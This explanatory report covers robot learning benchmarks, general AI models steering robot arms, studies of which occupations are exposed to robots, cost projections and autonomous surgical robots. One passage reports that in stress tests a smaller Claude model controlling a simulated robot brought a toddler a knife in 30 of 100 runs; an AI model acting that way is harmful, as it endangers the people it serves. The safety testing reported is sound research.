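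Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had completed 10 of them, or 11 counting an orange its robot peeled with a tool the rules didn't allow. The robots spread peanut butter, washed a greasy pan and went through a self-closing door. Most tasks required under nine hours of new data. On average, the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts.

Holson had expected some of the tasks to need a sense of force, but the robots had none. A camera close to the gripper showed how the rubber fingers and the bread bent under pressure, and the network learned to respond to what it showed. This weakens one of the sceptics' main arguments, that robots can't do delicate work until engineers build something like human skin. Hands still limited what the robots could do, though. The company did not attempt to hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out because its gripper was too wide to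 fit in the sleeve.

The other weakness was transferring skills to new conditions. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had been trained on those particular locks. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robots fail, and that each step towards generality seemed to need about ten times as much data. He still cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

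He published a harder set of tasks in January 2026, including hammering a nail and catching an egg. By early September 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) had found no announced solution to any of them.

The 52 percent success rate covers tasks for which the company had collected fresh demonstrations, so it isn't a robot's chance of doing any chore. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found robots fail about 88 percent of household tasks. Success rates mean little unless we know which tasks were tested, where, and how much training the robot had on each.

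### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested transfer more directly in September 2026. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had humanoid robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. The company calls this "zero-shot", though 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that only the homes and objects were new. Figure had already trained the robots on all three tasks elsewhere. Partly finished tasks earned no credit, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

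| Task | Successes in 140 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | 94 | 67% |
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 | 62% |
| Put away 13 to 15 toys | 56 | 40% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% |

These counts come from 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), which also includes rivals' reactions. The success rate for toys is only 40 percent partly because the task is long. If each toy is a separate step, a robot that puts away all 14 toys 40 percent of the time succeeds with about 94 percent of the individual toys.

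Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work needs reliability as well as generality. His company's robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 percent. At that rate, it would fold four garments in a row 96 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Figure's robot with four towels. The comparison is rough, since Figure's robot also had to put the towels in a basket in a home it had never entered.

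Nikolai Ensslen, an entrepreneur who is also developing humanoid robots, went further and said the results proved that imitation learning does not generalise. That is too strong, because pretraining on human videos did help the robots in new homes. An otherwise identical model without it succeeded about 9 percent of the time. Ensslen's definition of generalising requires a robot to work every time in a new place, which confuses generality with reliability.

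It is less clear whether more data will close the gap. Figure trained models on one, two, four and eight portions of its video collection, and each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. The company predicted the fourth result almost exactly from the first three. But it compared success in homes only between training with the videos and training without them, so nobody yet knows how much a given fall in prediction error would raise the 56 percent success rate.

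### General AI models at the controls

In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that general models steering a simulated arm directly finished between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks. The simulation paused while the models worked out each move, so slowness did not cause the failures. A surprising result came that autumn from GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had not built for robots. Within two weeks of its release on September 3, an OpenAI employee had connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, which improved with each attempt (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

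Astra uses the camera image to choose where the hand should go, and conventional software calculates the joint angles. On one set of tests it succeeded in 66.3 percent of attempts, or 74.8 percent when run through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and did better than specialised robot models (未尽研究, *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI*, 2026). *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports success rates of 90 percent for Astra and 30 percent for conventional control software on a test of picking out the right object, at a cost of about $5 an attempt.

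Precise contact is much harder for Astra. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Twenty attempts is a small test, and a robot with a true success rate of 80 percent would score 19 or 20 about 7 percent of the time. Xu Huazhe, who teaches at Tsinghua University and founded a robotics company, found that Astra could pick up chopsticks but could not push things with them, stack boxes or fold clothes (母, *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*, 2026). Speed is another limit. An attempt to use Astra to control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, lasted five seconds.

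One solution is to divide the work, with a general model deciding what to do and faster software carrying out the movements. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Astra directed a humanoid around a kitchen it had not been trained in by choosing from ready-made skills such as "pick" and "open drawer". The robot found medicine in a drawer that was out of view and threw away spoiled milk. These two demonstrations show that the arrangement can work, but not how often. Berman and colleagues found that a pretrained robot policy did worse overall when a general model supervised it, although the best supervisors helped on tasks that the policy couldn't do alone.

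### How soon demonstrations become dependable robots

Optimists now expect general models to improve robots as quickly as they have improved software. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October that robots might tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that GPT-7 might solve the whole problem. 徐 (2026) also reported in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* that Jim Fan's robotics laboratory at Nvidia reached about 99 percent on all its benchmarks overnight by switching to Astra.

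Progress in transfer supports them more than those benchmarks do. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported a model that could use new kitchen appliances and fold laundry with a robot it had no laundry data for. In August the start-up Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon matched it. These results came after the Epoch survey, so its judgement that transfer is rarely demonstrated is somewhat out of date.

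Understanding AI accepts that progress is fast but expects the remaining problems to take many years, perhaps decades, to solve. Some have little to do with AI. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for only 5 to 15 minutes before its motors need about ten minutes to cool. A robot on legs may fall on somebody if it loses power. Other problems arise in long tasks. Physical Intelligence's latest model could remember at most 15 minutes of what it had done, while a person assembling kitchen cabinets has to keep track of their work for hours.

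Proving reliability is also slow. To be 95 percent confident that a robot succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure, and someone has to reset the task after each one, for example by crumpling the towels again. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives this resetting work as a reason why robots are harder to compare than language models.

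The best precedent is probably the self-driving car. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were on the roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. A laundry-folding robot is less likely than a car to kill someone, and a firm can use it before it is fully reliable if a person can step in. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence described a service in which a partner firm's robots fold customers' clothes in laundromats and homes, and remote staff intervene when a robot needs help. The labour saved depends on how many robots each remote worker can look after.

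## Which occupations are exposed to robots?

Robots are dependable in warehouses designed for them but unreliable in unfamiliar homes, so a job's exposure to robots depends on where the work happens as well as what the worker does. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured this exposure for nearly every American occupation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University asked which jobs need abilities like those engineers are trying to give robots. Researchers at Anthropic asked which tasks robots can do now, and how many of those a robot could do more cheaply than a person. Both studies found the most exposure in physical jobs that need little schooling, but Anthropic's researchers estimated that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of American work.

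A 2019 score by Michael Webb preceded both. He used his method of matching patents to tasks on robot patents, which mostly describe programmed machines that repeat a movement in a factory, so his score is a poor guide to robots that learn. Other economists counted the robots that firms had installed, which shows where robots are but not where they could be used.

### Matching jobs to robot capabilities

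*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) adapts the method of Felten's AI index, which Seamans helped create.

1. They drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and government documents. The list includes grasping objects, moving over ground, planning a path, sensing touch and physically helping people.
2. They had a language model rate how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 for unrelated to 4 for strongly related. The model rated all 832 pairs 20 times, answering by turns as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. The researchers averaged the 20 ratings and divided by four.
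3. They added up each ability's 16 ratings to get a total, R, that can run from 0 to 16. Spatial orientation, which means knowing where you are in relation to the things around you, has the highest R, at 11.75. Manual dexterity has 7.00 and written expression has the lowest, 0.31.
4. They put R into Felten's formula in place of an ability's exposure to AI, so an occupation's raw score is its average R, weighted by how important each ability is and the level needed.

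The insurance clerk and the furniture remover from the example of Felten's index swap ranks on this measure. On Felten's index, the clerk scored 0.73 and the remover 0.24. Here R is 1.06 for written comprehension and 2.08 for trunk strength. With the same weights as before, the clerk scores (1.06 × 9 + 2.08 × 1) ÷ 10, or 1.16, and the remover scores (1.06 × 2 + 2.08 × 8) ÷ 10, or 1.88.

Finally, Sartor and colleagues subtracted the average raw score from each occupation's raw score and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. An average occupation therefore scores 0, and one that scores 1 is one standard deviation above average. Scores for the 774 occupations range from −2.38 to 2.11. Pile-driver operators score highest, followed by sewing machine operators and people who sew by hand. University teachers of foreign languages score lowest, just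 below political science teachers and telemarketers.

### Robots and language models reach opposite jobs

Sartor and colleagues compare their scores with Felten's scores for language models across the 682 occupations that have both. The table gives averages for some of the 22 job families. The columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Job family | Robots | Language models |
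|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transportation and moving goods | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |

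Of the 22 occupational families, construction and extraction is the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models. The rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure across all the families is −0.93, where −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Mertens and colleagues tested how often workers accept a model's output, and their results put the families in much the same order as the index's language-model ranking, which gives that ranking some outside support.

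An office clerk who retrains as a roofer to get away from language models therefore moves from an occupational family near the top of the ranking for exposure to language models to the family at the top of the ranking for exposure to robots. Whether that is a mistake depends on how soon robots can do a roofer's work at a price a roofing firm would pay, which these scores don't measure.

Exposure to robots falls as schooling and pay rise, the reverse of the pattern for language models. The researchers sorted occupations into 20 equal groups. Average exposure drops from 0.85 in the group that needs the least education to −1.22 in the group that needs the most. The drop is smaller for pay, from 0.23 in the lowest-paid group to −0.65 in the highest-paid. Exposure is highest in occupations with few women.

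### How much the ranking depends on robots

In one check, Sartor and colleagues left robot capabilities out of the index. They gave a 1 to each of O*NET's 19 physical and movement abilities and a 0 to the other 33, then ranked the occupations again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. The index therefore mostly measures how physical a job is, and the list of 16 capabilities changes the ranking little.

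Where the list affects the rankings, the results are sometimes odd. Airline pilots rank 14th of the 774 occupations because their work needs spatial orientation and depth perception, which the model linked closely to robot navigation. Dancers and fitness trainers rank lower than they would on physical ability alone because the model linked stamina only weakly to robots.

The formula also adds up capabilities as if each were useful by itself. A roofer has to keep her balance, carry a load and place a tile in the same few seconds, and a robot that could do only two of these couldn't do the job. The researchers acknowledge that the index can't represent a task that needs several capabilities at once.

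They describe the index as an upper bound on where robots could affect work, because they told the model to assume that a robot already has each capability and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation. But the index is a score with an average of zero, so it has no unit and can't set an upper limit on the share of jobs or hours that robots might take. The description is only a reason not to treat pile-driver operators' first place as a forecast.

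The order of the scores is more reliable than their size. Seven people rated 50 of the 832 pairs without seeing the model's answers. Their ranking was similar to the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but they rated 82 percent of the pairs higher than the model did.

### What today's robots can do

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, ranks occupations by their exposure to robots and estimates how exposed each one is. It defines a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, including driverless taxis. The study covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. Claude judged to what extent already demonstrated robots could do each physical task.

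Each task is rated by where robots can do it. The lowest rating is for tasks that robots can't do anywhere. The second is for tasks they can do only in a space designed for them, such as an assembly line. The third is for tasks they can do in an orderly place that people also use, such as a warehouse, and the highest is for tasks they can do even in unpredictable places such as streets. An occupation's score is the average of its task ratings, weighted by the time each task takes.

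Physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working time, and robots can do 74 percent of that work under some conditions, according to 최 (2026) in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. That is 34 percent of all working time (0.46 × 0.74). In *Physical AI*, an investor's report on the robot industry, Palihapitiya (2026) estimates that robots could do about two-thirds of this work only in spaces built for them. That leaves roughly 11 percent of working time that robots could do in an ordinary warehouse or on a street.

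Drivers and warehouse workers are among the most exposed. Robots can do 97 percent of the work of packers and packagers. Nurses and general repair workers have low exposure, because robots can do little of their work even under tightly controlled conditions. Adding language models raises the exposed share to about 80 percent of working time. Since language models can't lift or repair anything, about 12 of the remaining 20 percentage points are probably physical work that today's robots can't do. Anthropic describes the rest as highly interpersonal.

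The 34 percent includes any task a robot can do in a specially arranged space, whether or not any firm has arranged one. This is consistent with the survey by Rivière and Denain, who found that most industrial and household tasks had not reached commercial use. Arranging the space is realistic for a parcel warehouse, but a plumber has to work in a customer's kitchen as it is.

Sartor and colleagues compared the two indices and found a correlation of 0.78 across all 774 occupations. Some of the largest disagreements are over precision medical jobs such as dentist, oral surgeon and optometrist. These jobs score high on the MIT and New York index because they need steady hands and good depth perception, but near zero on Anthropic's because the robots demonstrated so far can do hardly any of the work. Bank tellers show the opposite pattern, presumably because machines already count and hand out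 cash. Someone choosing a career in dentistry would want to look at both scores, since the gap between them is the work that robot developers still have to do.

### What a robot costs for the same work

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff compared robots with people by estimating the annual cost of getting the same output from each. For robots, they counted the costs of purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision (中村, 2026, *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*).

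In an invented example, a warehouse pays a worker $40,000 a year to sort parcels, and a robot sorts half as many in the same time.

| Cost of one robot | Per year |
|---|---|
| Purchase and installation, $150,000 spread over five years | $30,000 |
| Maintenance and electricity | $8,000 |
| A quarter of a supervisor's $48,000 salary | $12,000 |
| Total | $50,000 |

The warehouse needs two robots to match one human sorter. Together they cost $100,000, two and a half times the sorter's pay. Better software could close most of this gap even if the price of the robot stayed the same. If the robot sorted twice as fast, the warehouse would need only one, which would cost $50,000. If the supervisor could also look after 12 robots instead of four, the total would fall to $42,000.

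Using estimates of this kind, Anthropic found robots cost-competitive for 0.3 percent of American work. In an average 40-hour week, robots could do about 13 and a half hours of the work in at least some settings, but they would be cheaper than people for about seven minutes of it.

Welding shows why so little work is exposed to robots. Robots with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves heavy parts into position, climbs ladders and checks the finished joint. 최 reports that automating all of these tasks would cost about five times as much as employing the welder. Many firms have automated the welding alone, but they still need someone to bring the parts.

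Svanberg and colleagues found that firms would save money by using computer vision to automate visual tasks worth 23 percent of the pay for such work. By comparison, robots are cheaper than workers for less than 1 percent of the work they can do. 中村 points to one reason: developers can copy software and send it anywhere, but somebody has to build, install and maintain every robot. Thousands of bakeries can share the cost of developing a vision system, but every robot needs its own motors.

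These figures rest on Claude's estimates of abilities, working time and costs, sometimes made by analogy with similar work, and nobody measured them in workplaces. Both 34 and 0.3 are levels, and Lyu and Thompson found that AI raters get levels wrong. According to the study, a 20 percent fall in robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. So if Claude overestimated costs by a similar margin, the true share today would be more than double the published one, though still tiny. Costs would have to be less than a third of the estimates for robots to be cheaper for a tenth of all work.

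### Forty years to reach a tenth of the work

Costs must fall by about 70 percent before robots are cheaper than people for 10 percent of American work. Anthropic expects this to take 40 years if robot prices keep to their past trend, a fall of about 3 percent a year. The arithmetic is compound interest in reverse. Each year leaves 97 percent of the previous year's price, so 40 years leave

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

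or 30 percent of today's price. The date is very sensitive to the yearly rate.

| Yearly fall in cost | Share of today's cost after 10 years | Years until 30 percent is left |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 40 |
| 6% | 54% | 19 |
| 9% | 39% | 13 |
| 12% | 28% | 9 |

Anthropic also worked out a faster scenario in which, according to Palihapitiya, costs fall up to four times as fast and robots reach the 10 percent mark around 2040. A 70 percent fall in costs by 2040 means an average of about 8 percent a year. At the full 12 percent a year, costs would fall that far by about 2035, so the decline presumably speeds up gradually.

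Robot prices have never fallen evenly, so a steady 3 percent decline is a weak assumption. *Robots and Employment* contrasts makers of transport machinery, who relied on welding robots, with makers of electronic machinery, who relied on assembly robots. The price of welding robots fell substantially, while that of assembly robots fell much less. Adachi used Japanese data that separate robots by the job they do and found that their cost fell by between 0 and 150 percent from 1992 to 2007, depending on the occupation. The upper figure must be in logarithmic units, since no price can fall by more than 100 percent, and it equals a drop of about 78 percent, or nearly 10 percent a year. At that pace, robots would get 70 percent cheaper in about 12 years, but in occupations at the bottom of the range they would not get cheaper at all.

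Mass production could also break the trend. Alexander (2026) notes in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* that Tesla's Optimus is in early production, and Musk told investors in October that the line was designed to make a million robots a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at that rate the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, which puts those sales at about 8,000 at most. Going from 8,000 to a million takes seven doublings. If each doubling cut the cost of a machine by 15 percent, which is a guess at the savings from mass production, the cost would fall to about 32 percent of its starting level. These savings would depend on finding buyers for a million humanoids, and the line's capacity is no evidence of that demand.

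The price of the machine is also only part of the cost. If the parcel robot's purchase and installation costs fell by 70 percent and nothing else changed, two robots would still cost $58,000 a year, compared with $40,000 for the sorter. Closing that gap would require faster robots that need less supervision, and both depend on how reliable the robots are. Sartor and colleagues cite earlier research that found deployment costs to be a bigger obstacle than hardware, and note that robots able to generalise should be easier to install and program. Costs could therefore fall much faster than the price trend suggests if AI improves, but could stay high despite cheaper motors if it disappoints.

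中村 adds that the calculation holds wages and the content of jobs fixed. If pay rose by 1 percent a year while robot costs fell by 3 percent, the same gap would close in about 30 years, or slightly longer because the supervisors would also earn more.

Earlier predictions about robots were too optimistic, which is a reason for caution about the faster dates. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised in 2005 that every household would have a robot by 2020. They still think recent progress is real. When they had Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations, one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. They designed the tests to provoke failures, so the rate is a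 poor guide to normal use, but an employer who worries about one such accident will keep paying someone to supervise the robot.

Besides cost, Anthropic names robots' abilities, customers' preferences and regulation as obstacles, so firms might take longer to use robots than the 40 years it would take for them to become cheaper for a tenth of the work. The rate of 3 percent a year looks too slow for warehouses and driving, where software is improving quickly and the setting is either arranged for robots or well mapped. Robots can do little repair or building-site work today, so their price is not yet the main problem there.

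### Exposed jobs over the past fifty years

Anthropic found that wages and employment declined more over the past 50 years in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. Each year over the same period, robots became able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. Robots can now do 74 percent of physical work. If that pace held, they would be able to do about 88 percent in 40 years.

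This comparison can't show that robots caused the declines, because the same factory workers also faced imports, offshoring and other new machinery. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to separate these causes in American labour markets, and found that exposure to robots was only weakly correlated with exposure to the others. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. In an area with 100,000 people, 60,000 of them working, that means 60 more robots and 180 to 340 fewer people in work, or three to six fewer per robot. Adachi found that a 10 percent fall in the cost of Japanese robots was associated with wages growing 1.2 percent a year more slowly in the affected American occupations.

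Given these estimates, robots probably account for part of the 50-year decline. The estimates are for programmed industrial robots, however, and a learning robot that needs a remote supervisor may replace fewer people, at least at first.

Robots may have hurt exposed workers for decades even though they are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of the work. This is probably because the 0.3 percent includes only work that people still do. Once a robot is clearly cheaper, firms tend to give it the task, and the task's hours drop out of the total. Much of the welding on car bodies dropped out this way long ago.

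The 40-year projection, a rise from 0.3 to 10 percent of working time, adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Careers last roughly 40 years, so retirement alone opens up about 2.5 percent of jobs a year, about ten times that rate. Even the faster scenario, at about 0.7 points a year, would be well below the retirement rate.

Work exposed to robots is not spread evenly across the country. Sartor and colleagues estimate that 7 percent of workers in the District of Columbia are in industries highly exposed to robots, compared with 24 percent in Kentucky. For the same national figure to come true, trucking, warehousing or factory work in Kentucky would have to lose workers much faster than they retire.

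## Can a robot perform surgery without a surgeon?

Oral surgeons score high on one index of exposure to robots, because the work needs steady hands, and near zero on another, because today's robots can do hardly any of it. Surgery in general also demands more than today's robots can do. Machines already mill bone and cut away prostate tissue by following a plan that a surgeon has approved. Robots that adjust to soft tissue as it moves have sewn pigs' intestines and removed rabbits' appendixes under supervision, but they had not been used on patients by early 2026.

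The operation is also only one part of a surgeon's job. When a woman arrives with pain under her ribs, the surgeon works out whether gallstones are the cause and whether surgery would do her more good than harm, then explains the choice so that she can consent or refuse. After removing her gallbladder, the surgeon watches for leaking bile, treats any complications and sees her again at a clinic. Software that reads scans and records could help with much of this without a robot. The experiments with robots cover only the operation, and usually one phase of it.

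### Levels of surgical autonomy

"Robotic surgery" in a hospital usually means remote control. With the da Vinci, the most widely used system, the surgeon sits at a console and the robot's instruments copy her hand movements inside the patient. Surgeons used it for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

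Researchers grade surgical robots by how much the robots do without the surgeon. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched 37,981 records for surgical robots that the US regulator cleared between 2015 and 2023, and found 49 (*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*).

| Level | Who does what | Example | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon controls the instruments throughout | Da Vinci | 42 |
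| 2. Task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task and the robot carries it out | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan for the patient, and the surgeon approves it and watches | TSolution One, which mills bone for new knees and hips | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None | 0 |
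| 5. Full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation with no human | None | 0 |

Of the other two Level 3 robots, one guides needles for prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. All three work on a target that hardly moves, or moves in simple ways. They resemble a factory arm that welds every car frame in the same spot, except that they follow a different plan for each patient.

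Researchers don't apply the levels consistently. Some put the da Vinci at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, rates both bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea by themselves. Lee's rating fits the definitions better, since a machine that carries out an approved plan isn't making medical decisions. But the review is right that machines already cut human tissue without anyone operating the controls.

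### STAR and the pig intestine

Soft tissue is harder to operate on because it moves while the robot works. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews together two cut ends of intestine. Poor stitching can let the contents of the bowel leak into the abdomen. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure, and the journal Science Robotics published an account of it in 2022.

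1. A surgeon cuts the intestine, hangs the two ends from the abdominal wall with threads, and puts markers that show up in infrared light on the corners.
2. A neural network watches the markers and detects the pause between breaths. The robot then maps the tissue in three dimensions and offers two stitching plans, one with extra stitches in the corners.
3. The operator chooses a plan.
4. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
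5. The camera checks the markers again. If one has moved more than 3 millimetres, the system tells the operator that it needs a new plan.

The team first compared STAR with surgeons on synthetic bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing.

| | STAR | Surgeon steering a da Vinci | Surgeon with hand-held instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
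| Variation in the gap between stitches | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 32 minutes | 51 minutes |

Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR was more consistent and accurate than expert surgeons. The comparison somewhat favours the robot, because its software was set to space stitches exactly 3 millimetres apart, while the surgeons sewed as they would in a patient and placed their stitches closer together.

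STAR then operated on four live pigs. It placed 66 percent of its 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt, down from 83 percent on synthetic bowel. Inside the abdomen, it also had to deal with swollen tissue, leaking gas and tools that bent under pressure. A surgeon who sewed a fifth pig for comparison placed 57 percent correctly at the first attempt. All four of STAR's pigs survived the week, and the team saw no difference in healing.

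The operator had to approve each firing of the needle, and STAR took 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 for the surgeon. If the operator has to be a surgeon, STAR took up more than twice as much of a surgeon's time as sewing by hand. The whole procedure lasted about four hours, and people also did most of the work before and after the sewing.

### SRT-H and the gallbladder

STAR depends on markers and on rules that engineers wrote. Some of the same researchers at Johns Hopkins University then tried learning from demonstrations, the method behind most household robots. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to do the phase of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips two tubes shut and cuts them.

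People produced the training data by steering the robot through the 17 steps on 34 pig organs outside the body, for about 17 hours in total, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Annotators labelled each step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube".

SRT-H splits the work between two neural networks. Every three seconds, the upper network processes the last five images from the camera inside the body. It names the next step and predicts whether the robot needs a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". The lower network turns either the step or the correction into about two seconds of movement. A surgeon can therefore read what the robot is about to do and overrule it in plain words.

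The system also had to learn to recover from mistakes. According to the team's project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the people recording demonstrations deliberately put the robot into failed positions, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to correct them. Once during the tests, the robot moved the clip applier toward both tubes at the same time, and the upper network redirected it to one.

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight organs it had not seen before. People only loaded clips and changed tools. The upper network identified the right step 97 percent of the time and the right correction 70 percent of the time. In a five-minute run, it would choose a step 100 times and get about three wrong. A robot that couldn't recover from a wrong choice would have only about a 5 percent chance of finishing such a run, so SRT-H's success on all eight organs depended on its ability to recover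 from mistakes.

The robot could make these corrections because it had not yet done anything irreversible. It can move a misplaced gripper back, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong tube. Eight successes are also a small sample, since a robot that succeeded 69 percent of the time would have a 5 percent chance of completing eight out of eight.

SRT-H was about 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon, but it moved more smoothly. Axel Krieger, who led the work, called it "a proof of concept" in the Healthcare in Europe article *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. His team wants to attempt a complete operation next.

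### Live animals in 2026

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues at Seoul National University and the company Rosota tested a learning robot on live animals. They clipped small sensors onto a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. A neural network trained on these recordings then operated on four other rabbits, controlling two robot arms and the electric current that cuts the tissue.

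The network completed three of the four removals. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped one arm before the network had moved it, and people finished the operation. All four animals survived the week. In each successful operation, the network was in control for 15 to 34 seconds, after the surgeon had put the instruments in place.

The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the network which of four phases the operation was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, bringing in the cutter or cutting. The team had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing, because the camera's pictures differed from those in the training data. Household robots have the same transfer problem, and here it affected the task that the upper network does in SRT-H.

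In simulation, Yee's team let training change more and more of the part of the network that interprets images. The network's predictions of the surgeon's movements improved steadily, but the share of runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the opening in the abdomen rose from 6 to 69 percent. This result matters for robots in general because Figure used prediction error to argue that more video makes its humanoids better.

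Humanoid robots have removed gallbladders from live pigs, but a surgeon controlled them. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes two operations in which a Unitree G1 held surgical instruments while a senior surgeon controlled it from a console. A person at the bedside did most of the assisting, and surgeons placed the clips by hand. Both operations succeeded, with some bleeding and spilt bile in the second. The team had to reposition or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second.

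In a standard training exercise, medically trained participants were faster and made fewer errors with the G1 than with hand-held instruments. The G1 was still much slower than the da Vinci, averaging 560 seconds against 118. When it traced a circle 80 millimetres across, it strayed by about 10 millimetres, while surgical robots are accurate to about 1 millimetre.

Autonomous tumour removal is further off. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three earlier studies in which a robot autonomously removed a solid tumour-like mass. In one, the robot peeled a rubber tumour out of a soft pad. Surgeons treating cancer have to cut through healthy tissue around a tumour whose edge they often can't see.

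### Why surgical data are scarce

For more than a decade, the main public collection of surgical robot demonstrations contained three hours of recordings. In April 2026, a group of more than 50 institutions released 780 hours from 20 types of robot. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the largest open collection of its kind. By comparison, Figure's app gathers 780 hours of household video in about 22 minutes.

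Surgical data are hard to collect because hospitals must protect patients' privacy and get ethical approval, and makers of surgical robots don't readily open their machines to outside recording. General robot data are a poor substitute. Broad pretraining on robot data greatly improved performance in household tasks, but in a suturing test the general robot foundation models did worse than a smaller network trained only on about six hours of suturing.

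Nelson and colleagues adapted a general model to the new collection, and it finished a full suturing task in 25 percent of trials. None of the other models they tested ever did. The gain may not carry over to other operations. When Yee's team tried the same model on its simulated rabbit appendix, no version of it closed an instrument on the tissue.

The data could still grow quickly, because the da Vinci can record a surgeon's movements as a by-product of every operation. If its maker, Intuitive Surgical, kept one hour of recordings from each procedure in 2025, it would have about 4,000 times as much data as the open collection. Yee's sensors would extend recording to surgery with hand-held instruments, which made up three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in a US sample from 2012 to 2019.

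### Which obstacles more examples could remove

Handling movement, unusual anatomy and bleeding during surgery is largely pattern-based work. Surgeons learn it from earlier cases, and a learning system could too if it had enough recordings.

Researchers have made the most progress on tissue movement. In live pigs, STAR's network recognised the pause between breaths about 90 percent of the time. Chest surgery will take longer to automate because the lungs move, the organs between them shift and the great vessels lie close by, as *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* points out. Some of the difficulty is hardware. STAR's force sensor sits on the arm outside the body, where it can't distinguish the pull of the thread from the pressure of the opening the instrument passes through.

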